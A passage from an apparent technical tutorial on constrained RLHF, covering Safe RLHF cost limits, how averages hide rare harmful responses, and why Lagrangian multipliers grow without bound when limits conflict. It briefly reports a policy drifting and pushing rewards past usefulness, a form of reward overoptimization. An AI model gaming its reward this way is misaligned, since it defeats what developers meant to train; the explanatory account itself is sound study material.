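The developer chooses the limit, but its meaning depends on other people's judgements. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled harm using 14 categories, and the cost model learned from their labels. The research team then set the limit on the average cost at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. To change the limit, a developer must decide how much risk is acceptable.

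An average can also hide serious failures. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3 and the policy meets the limit, even though one response in ten is very harmful. If the harmful responses all come from medical questions, adding more harmless prompts will lower the average cost without making medical answers safer. A separate limit for each type of prompt, or a limit on the share of harmful responses, would be more informative. The fixed penalty has the same problem, because it also applies to the average.

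If a preference reward tends to fall during training, its level before training is a natural lower limit. The developer also has to constrain the reward that matters. In the GRPO runs on mathematics and code described earlier, correctness still fell when a Lagrangian rule adjusted the auxiliary weight.

### When the limits conflict

Sometimes no policy can meet every limit. In the three-response example, no response earns more than 1 point from the two rewards together, so no policy can average 0.6 on the task reward and 0.5 on the preference reward. The two shortfalls add up to at least 0.1 at every update. With $\eta = 1$, the sum of the two multipliers grows by at least 0.1 each time, so the multipliers never settle.

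As the multipliers grow, the KL penalty becomes relatively too weak to restrain the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they set their limits too high: the policy drifted further and raised its rewards past the point where they were useful. Dividing by $1 + \mu$, as in Safe RLHF, preserves the KL penalty but reduces the weight on helpfulness, which falls to 1 per cent at $\mu = 99$.

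Capping the multipliers keeps them from growing indefinitely, but a multiplier stuck at its cap acts as a fixed weight, and the policy still misses the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues, when searching for good limits, gave each set of limits at most an eighth of the training steps so that one unreachable set would not use up the run.

A multiplier that climbs steadily while its shortfall stays the same suggests that the limit is unreachable, but this can also happen when the policy has stopped learning. Training a copy of the model on the constrained reward alone can help distinguish the two cases. If the copy reaches the required level, the limit probably conflicts with another one, and the developer has to decide which to relax. If the copy also falls short, the limit may be too high for the model, or the training may need fixing.
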